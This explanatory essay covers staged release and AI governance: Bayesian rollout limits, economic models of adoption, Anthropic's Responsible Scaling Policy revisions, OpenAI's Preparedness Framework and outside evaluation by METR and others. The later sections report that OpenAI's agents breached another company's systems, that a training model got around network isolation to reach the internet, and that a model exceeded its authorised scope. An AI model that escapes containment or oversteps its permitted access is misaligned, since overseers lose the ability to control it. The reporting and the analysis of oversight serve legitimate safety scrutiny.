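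*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) describes a way to limit the harm from an update released in stages. The company sets a budget for the total loss, on a measure such as sales, that the update may cause among users who receive it, and a small allowed probability of exceeding that budget. After each stage, it revises its beliefs about the update's effect using Bayes' rule. It then calculates the largest next group that keeps the risk of exceeding the budget within that stage's share of the allowed probability. If the allowed probability is 5% and three stages have equal shares, each stage gets about 1.7%. If even a small group would be too risky, nobody gets the update in the next stage. A company that expects to modify the update between stages can hold back part of the budget for later ones.

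### A release to 1,000, 10,000 and 1,000,000 users

Suppose a company plans to release a product to 1,000 people, then 10,000 more, then 1,000,000 more. Its starting belief about the rate of serious incidents is a Beta(1, 999) distribution. A Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution works like a record of *a* users with an incident and *b* without one, so the expected rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*), or 1 in 1,000 here. To apply Bayes' rule, the company adds each new user to the matching count.

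If the first stage has no incidents, the distribution becomes Beta(1, 1,999) and the expected rate falls to 1 in 2,000. If the second stage also has none, the distribution becomes Beta(1, 11,999) and the expected rate falls to 1 in 12,000. Each row below applies if the earlier stages had no incidents.

| Stage | Users | Expected rate beforehand | Expected incidents | Chance of no incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
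| 1 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 17% |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 12,000 | 83 | 1% |

Even after the best possible results in the first two stages, the company should expect 83 serious incidents in the third, because that stage is 100 times as large as the second and the expected rate has fallen only to a sixth of what it was. The 83 is an average, and there is about a 5% chance of more than 250.

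The company can use the same sum to limit the next stage. If it will accept at most five expected incidents per stage, the third stage can have no more than 5 × 12,000 = 60,000 users. If it wants at most a 5% chance of exceeding five incidents, which is closer to the rule in Li and colleagues, the limit is about 18,500. It can write down the first version before anyone has used the product:

largest next stage = accepted incidents × (1,000 + users so far) ÷ (1 + incidents so far)

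Under this rule, a single incident halves the size of the next stage. The company would need about 199,000 users without an incident before it could release to a million people at once and expect at most five incidents.

Smaller stages reduce harm only if the company is willing to stop. Suppose it releases to 60,000 people and sees the five incidents it expected. Its estimate is still 1 in 12,000, so it should expect another 78 incidents if it releases to the remaining 940,000. The rule would allow another stage of 60,000, and then another, even if a rate of 1 in 12,000 were unacceptable. The plan therefore also needs a maximum incident rate for the full release.

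The answer depends heavily on the starting belief, even after 11,000 users. If the company had started with a Beta(0.5, 499.5) or Beta(2, 1,998) distribution, both of which have the same expected rate of 1 in 1,000, it would expect 43 or 154 incidents in the third stage, respectively, instead of 83. Someone who rejects all three starting beliefs can still calculate that a rate of about 1 in 3,700 would produce 11,000 users without an incident 5% of the time. At that rate, a million users would have about 270 incidents.

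### When the sum fails

The calculation relies on the assumption that the next million users will be like the earlier ones, which can be wrong for several reasons. One is that some harms appear only at scale. A program that writes persuasive false reviews may do little damage with 11,000 users, but with a million it could make all reviews useless. Li and colleagues assume that one user's results don't depend on who else has the update, so their method wouldn't detect this harm either.

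The company may also change the product between stages. If it treats the changed product as entirely new, the expected rate returns to 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 incidents among a million users. If it instead gives the old record partial weight, for example by counting each earlier user as a tenth of a user, the expected rate is 1 in 2,100, or 476 incidents. The company should specify in the plan, before the first stage, which changes reset the count, because when it is about to expand it will be inclined to call every change minor.

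Users adapt as well. The first 1,000 may be enthusiasts who follow the instructions, and people who want to misuse the product may arrive later and share what works. If misuse made the rate ten times higher in the third stage, the company would see about 830 incidents. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends that regulators revise their rules as they learn, and lists people's reactions to those rules as one of the difficulties. Choosing early users at random keeps enthusiasts from selecting themselves, but it does not stop people from learning from one another how to misuse the product.

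Finally, some harms take time to appear. In Pocock's lymphoma trial, doctors could need several weeks to see whether a tumour had shrunk, and he suggests waiting a fixed period, such as three months, before counting a patient. The company should count a user as free of incidents only after enough time has passed for an incident to appear and for someone to report it. If it releases to 11,000 people on Monday and finds no incidents by Friday, it has learned almost nothing about harms that take a year to appear.

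### Learning from time, use or tests

Economists have modelled a broader version of the same problem by asking how fast society should adopt a technology while still learning about its harms. Three models of AI adoption give different answers, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that learning takes time but doesn't require use. The technology may lead to a disaster, which would arrive at a random time regardless of how many industries have adopted it. In their example, it would take 20 years on average. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. If the probability starts at 20%, it falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. But half of the industries using the technology when a disaster strikes can't switch back. Society therefore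 does best to adopt slowly at first and speed up later. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year.

If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption here because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses relatively little. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth should speed up adoption.

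Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms come to light only through use, and are more likely to do so the more widely people use the technology. Suppose there are two periods that count equally. Full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4. Without learning, it is worth adopting only if the chance of harm is below 25%. Now suppose the chance is 30%, that full adoption reveals the truth after one period, and that society can then withdraw the technology. Adopting it loses 0.2 on average in the first period but gains 0.7 in the second, because society continues only if it is safe. A planner who would otherwise have rejected the technology should adopt it at once, and the same is true for any chance of harm up to 40%. (The formula printed in the 2024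 manuscript would give 67%, because of a sign error.)

If society can't withdraw the technology, the best course is often partial adoption:

| Can society withdraw it? | Chance of harm | Best first-period adoption without learning | With learning from use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | None | Full |
| No | 20% | Full | 67% |
| No | 28% | None | 43% |

Gans calls the learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's model "lab learning", because people can discover the harm without adopting the technology. In the first row, waiting a period for a laboratory result is better than adopting at once only if the laboratory would detect at least 78% of harmful technologies. Much of the difference between the two models therefore depends on how much a test without ordinary users can reveal. Gans thinks laboratories can find direct effects but may miss those that depend on how people respond. For example, a new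 social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test and still change behaviour once everyone uses it.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a regulator that either allows immediate release or requires a test on a limited group and uses the results to permit or forbid wider release. They assume that small tests are disproportionately informative. With one of the values their formula allows, a test a quarter of the size needed to guarantee results still has a 50% chance of producing them. They also assume that the harm seen in the test equals the long-run harm plus random error that averages zero, and that harm to others grows in proportion to the number of users. The company's calculation for its three stages makes similar assumptions, so the paper's model doesn't help with harms that appear late or only at scale.

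Guerreiro and colleagues prefer a required test to a tax on harm because developers may be more optimistic than the regulator, and the regulator can't observe their beliefs. An optimistic developer expects to pay little tax and releases too soon. The three-stage release has the same weakness if the company chooses its own starting belief. A company that starts at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 could release to 500,000 people on the first day and still expect only five incidents. A regulator or monitoring board should therefore set or at least approve the starting belief.

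Recent work has extended these models. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a regulator who doesn't know what companies have learned privately. It finds that a good policy is a limit on use that the regulator raises or lowers as it becomes more or less confident about safety, much like the limit on the next stage described above. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, Gans showed in 2025 that taxes set in advance can achieve the best outcome. They attribute the difference from their own result to the private beliefs in their model. They also cite a 2026 paper by Lian and Schaab on how competition between countries affects the incentive to regulate.

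Stages differ in length and size, and the models help show which to change. If a harm takes time to appear however many people use the product, the company should lengthen the stage before adding users. If the harm appears only with wide use and the company can withdraw the product, a larger stage will reveal it sooner. If withdrawal wouldn't stop the harm, for instance because users could keep and copy the product, the company should learn as much as it can from tests before the first stage. The three-stage sum treats these harms alike, so the company needs a separate count and waiting period for each.

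### Harms to test for and responses to rehearse

A company can count only the incidents it looks for, so before the first stage a scenario team could write accounts of how the release might go wrong and identify the first visible sign of trouble in each. If one account involves users sharing a way around the product's safeguards, the company might monitor public forums as well as complaints. It could also give the account to a red team, experts who try to make the product fail.

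Some responses work only if people prepare them before the harm occurs. Gans's example is AI-generated forgeries of historical records. A library could guard against them by storing authentic records now with dates that nobody can alter, but once convincing forgeries are common, it will be harder to tell which records are authentic. He also suggests investing early in cybersecurity and in tools against misinformation. Such investments make a release safer and can reduce the need to learn quickly from use, because an undetected harm does less damage.

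Rehearsal can also change how many serious incidents the plan should expect. Suppose the company adds 100,000 users a day in the third stage and takes three days to notice a problem and halt the release. At a rate of 1 in 12,000, about 25 of the 300,000 people who join in that time will have a serious incident. If staff learn from a practice run how to halt the release within a day, the number falls to about 8. They may also learn that nobody on duty at the weekend has the authority to halt it, which the company would not have learned from 11,000 users without an incident.

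## What AI developers' staged commitments have done in practice

A company that releases an ordinary product in stages can count the incidents among its first 11,000 users. Developers of the most capable AI systems also fear harms that would be unacceptable even once, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, so several of them have tied their stages to what a model can do in tests. The earliest of these commitments dates from 2023, and developers have since faced some events they had planned for and others they hadn't.

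### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment requires a developer to have a specified safeguard in place if a model reaches a specified capability, or else to delay training or release until the safeguard is in place. Holden Karnofsky made the case for such commitments in a 2024 paper. People who disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive can still accept the same commitment.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) later described it as a way to deal with risks that didn't exist when the company wrote the policy but could emerge quickly. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, Anthropic would have to protect it more strictly against misuse and theft. The company described the second and third levels in detail but left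 the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them. A flood authority would do the same if it set the trigger for raising its wall but left a later council to set the trigger for moving the town. In both cases, the people who make the later decision will know how each option would affect them.

In May 2025, Anthropic followed one branch of its plan much as written when it activated the third level, ASL-3, for the relevant models. To meet that level, it had developed classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic says that when it couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it added the safeguards anyway, accepting that they might be unnecessary.

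### Nine versions of one policy

The policy itself changed often. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions in less than three years.

| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Replaces fixed tests with a reasoned case that a model is far from each threshold; adds a threshold for AI research; tests every six months instead of three |
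| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrows the kinds of insider that ASL-3 security must withstand |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; states that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
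| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold again; requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions |

Some of these changes are hard to interpret from outside. In its review of the first year, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then doubled the interval between rounds, arguing that teams would test better under less time pressure. The reason is sensible, but a company that found the tests inconvenient could have given the same one.

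Version 2.2 took effect the month Anthropic activated ASL-3, and it reduced the range of insiders the safeguards had to stop. The earlier wording had excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. The new wording excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the danger, because many people could more easily misuse it by getting around its safeguards. That may be right, but when a company relaxes a standard in the month it first applies, outsiders can't tell whether the company learned something or couldn't meet the standard.

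### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped this commitment in Version 3.0. It now separates what it will do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't.

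Anthropic's revised policy kept the ASL-3 protections, an executive responsible for the policy and a channel for staff to report violations. It added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals that Anthropic doesn't treat as binding, and Risk Reports every three to six months. Anthropic also promised outside review of these reports in some circumstances.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced an appendix on competitors, which contains the escape clause. In version 3.4, the main commitments apply to "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

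| Situation | What the appendix requires |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until Anthropic can make a strong case for safety, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make a strong case for safety | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does |
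| A close competitor can't make that case, or the evidence is unclear | No delay |

Anthropic says its previous policy applied regardless of what other developers did. Now a single careless rival, or a lack of evidence about rivals, can release Anthropic from its duty to delay. The company admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. It may still pause voluntarily, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

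Anthropic must meet extra requirements to use the clause. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. If Anthropic uses such a comparison to justify going ahead when risk across the industry is high, it must also explain the comparison and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. These requirements may deter weak excuses, though the people who judge the excuses all belong to Anthropic's own structure.

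Anthropic had also set a procedure for revising the policy. The chief executive and the responsible executive propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside comparison of the first two versions, quotes the same procedure from version 2.0. Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to record the changes and publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect. But the procedure allows any change, including a complete rewrite, requires no advance notice and gives nobody outside the company a veto.

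### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier.

Whether this justifies continuing depends on how dangerous the developer is compared with its rivals. Suppose Anthropic's models have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival's have a 20% chance, independently of each other. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 21.6%. If Anthropic pauses, the chance falls to 20%, so the pause increases the total risk if it raises the rival's risk by more than 1.6 points. But if Anthropic's models are as dangerous as the rival's, the combined chance is 36%, and a pause removes 16 points of it. The argument is strong only if Anthropic is much safer than its rivals, and outsiders can't simply take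 its word for that.

Anthropic also found its thresholds much harder to interpret than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act together, but an unclear result gave it a weak case. It also thought that politics had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.

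Leaving the fourth and fifth levels blank gave Anthropic an incentive to define them weakly. A RAND report had judged that the highest level of security against theft, which would stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise by writing definitions that were easy to meet, but it says it rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's purpose. Rewriting the policy openly was more honest, since outsiders could at least see that Anthropic had dropped the promise.

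### The dispute over version 3.0

Karnofsky supported the rewrite. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky now considers the earlier specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made those commitments.

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for developers and governments to trust one another. He gives the company credit for announcing the change in advance. In a second post on version 3.0, he calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change the contents at any time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, responded to Anthropic's reasons by saying that a promise is not a commitment if its author can rewrite it. GovAI, an AI policy research centre, had a more mixed view.

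Anthropic built better safeguards to comply with the policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, so Habryka's objection goes too far if it means that the policy had no effect. Anthropic also drew hostile coverage and lost trust when it rewrote the policy, and penalties of that kind can make a public promise binding.

But the policy never faced a severe test. Anthropic says it met ASL-3 at a reasonable cost. It then withdrew the promise before reaching the levels that might have been very expensive or impossible to meet. A commitment like this can still help a company set priorities, but outsiders shouldn't rely on it when the company would have most to lose by keeping it.

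The Roadmap that partly replaced it has produced some results. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outside participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays people to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists this goal as completed on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Because Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result, this is better evidence of the company's effort than of the Roadmap's power to bind it.

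### The threshold for automated research

It can be hard to tell whether a trigger has been met, as with the AI research threshold. Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers this threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also does so if AI progress becomes at least twice as fast, plausibly in large part because of automation, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. Crossing the threshold would bring the appendix on competitors into force and require outside review of any Risk Report with important redactions, but it wouldn't by itself stop any work.

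On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Under its existing plan, Anthropic had updated its beliefs and carried out a planned step, but it replaced that plan two weeks later.

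Anthropic then revised the threshold twice more. In April, it clarified that doubling the rate of progress meant progress in AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. In July, it decided that steady or slowing progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that other causes might continue to offset AI's contribution, so nobody should assume that the trend would accelerate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses the new definition. Both changes are reasonable clarifications, but each excludes a reading under which the models would have crossed the threshold sooner.

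METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, then examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The policy's threshold is 2, which is within that interval, so the estimate can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. The two figures may also use different baselines. The policy measures against progress without significant help from AI, but some of the progress before October 2025 may already have had such help.

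After reading her colleagues' report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. By the time METR published the review in November, almost four months later, Anthropic had finished training at least two more models.

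On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. If the report is right, a second planned trigger has been met, but a short AI-written summary on a Swedish news site is weak evidence.

### OpenAI's pauses and its three stages

OpenAI made similar if-then commitments in its *Preparedness Framework*. If a model reaches a "High" capability threshold, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing it. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. A group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In April 2025, *Updating our Preparedness Framework* introduced separate reports on whether the safeguards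 work.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next month, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on hold. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI had also judged that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said teams couldn't proceed until they met the new requirements, however long that took.

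The hold on Astra seems to have followed the existing plan, because the framework already required safeguards during development at the Critical level. The tougher standards for other work changed the plan. OpenAI was rewriting its framework just as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it, much as Anthropic had done. But the changes OpenAI described made the requirements stricter, so they are harder to explain as an excuse for carrying on.

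On 20 September, a model in training got around OpenAI's network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A capability threshold is the wrong trigger for responding to this kind of event, because the problem was containment. The halt is closer to the flood authority's general stop rule for events outside the plan. OpenAI now has a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, which makes such a halt easier to plan for.

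OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, sets out three stages:

- In the research stage, OpenAI trains, tests and uses models in isolated environments. It believes that it should train its most advanced models without live internet access.
- In internal deployment, employees use the models for practical work.
- In external deployment, the models become available to people and organisations more broadly.

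A model has to pass a safety review before each advance. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies most on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains access to more systems, OpenAI relies more on the behaviour it has trained into the model and on controls in the surrounding software.

These stages differ from a release to 1,000 and then 10,000 users because a model can do serious harm before it has any customers. Both the July breach and the September escape happened in testing or training, so a safety review before release would have come too late to prevent them.

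OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a later version of the model, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters had reported in September that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. On this account, a gate worked as planned by stopping a model that didn't meet the standard. But OpenAI published its description of the stages about seven weeks after news of the decision, so the description is weak evidence that the gate and its pass mark existed beforehand.

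### A 14-day wait and a six-week delay

Anthropic announced two more measures on 30 November 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. It has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then.

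In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), presents the company's voluntary actions as first steps towards a law he proposes. The law would require risk assessments, audits, evaluators working inside companies, limits on the speed of self-improvement, and a slower pace of development at the frontier. It would also impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, far longer than Anthropic's own.

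The difference could be large. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every six weeks, roughly the pace of the three recent unreleased models that METR described, and needs each model to build the next. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to eight weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it to between 15 and 19 weeks. The real effects would be smaller because researchers could keep using the older model while they waited.

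The waiting period is a new rule, so Anthropic has rewritten part of its plan. The training delay reflected a change in Anthropic's beliefs within the existing plan. Anthropic had decided that it needed more time, and its policy already allowed it to pause. Amodei says that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one led to the delay, so no trigger had fired.

The possible extension in January resembles a trigger, but Anthropic hasn't stated a threshold for it. Anthropic says it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues during the delay, which is evidence of a lot of work but not of how serious the issues were or how many remain. If Anthropic starts training in January, outsiders won't know what result would have made it extend the delay.

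Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. The waiting period is also hard to check because it exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. The best evidence for the delay is in the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, where the company told investors in October that it had recently delayed training a new model for more than a month. Tech Trenches believes Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But having to report a delay truthfully doesn't oblige the company to delay again.

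### Who could verify the next revision

Outside evaluators can see evidence that the public can't. METR spent about 11 weeks on its assessment, and its funding gives it some independence. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story, says that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models. METR reported that Anthropic's public Risk Report understated the acceleration, which a company would be reluctant to disclose about itself.

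METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers still can't check most of METR's reasoning. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also promises a report on where the company stands against its policy. His argument is a fair reason to withhold technical details, but a weaker reason to withhold a plain statement of whether the company has crossed its own threshold.

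OpenAI has agreements with four evaluators, listed in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will look for models that might covertly work against their developers, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. These tasks should reveal weaknesses in models and safeguards, but as ITPro describes them, none involves checking whether OpenAI followed its own rules for moving between stages. Anthropic's policy comes closer to such a check by requiring an outside review of its procedures about once a year, though the company may have rewritten the rules only a month before the review.

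Evaluators also depend on the company for access. Amodei had promised them employee-like access, but Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have provided less, partly to protect their intellectual property.

Laws can penalize developers for breaking promises they have published. Anthropic says that California, New York and the European Union have started to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. But developers can write a separate document to comply with the law. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its scaling policy. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework for legal requirements, and its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond those requirements. Regulators may therefore be unable to enforce the more ambitious promises, though developers might make fewer of them if regulators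 could.

California has also sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general says the July breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro. A lawsuit may force a company to produce records it would rather keep private, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

Mengesha's proposed Scenario Response Registry would help with the missing dates and pass marks. Developers would register in advance how they would respond to particular scenarios. If OpenAI had registered a pass mark before testing GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders would know whether it followed a rule when it shelved the model. Dated entries would also make later changes easy to spot, and they needn't reveal how a company trains its models.

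A registry can't show whether a registered event has happened, and it can't cover scenarios nobody imagined. It would work best if an evaluator with inside access confirmed the facts and a regulator could penalise false reports. For the January decision, Anthropic could have registered the security tests it wanted to pass, the results that would extend the delay and the length of the first extension. METR or another evaluator could then have confirmed the results before training began.
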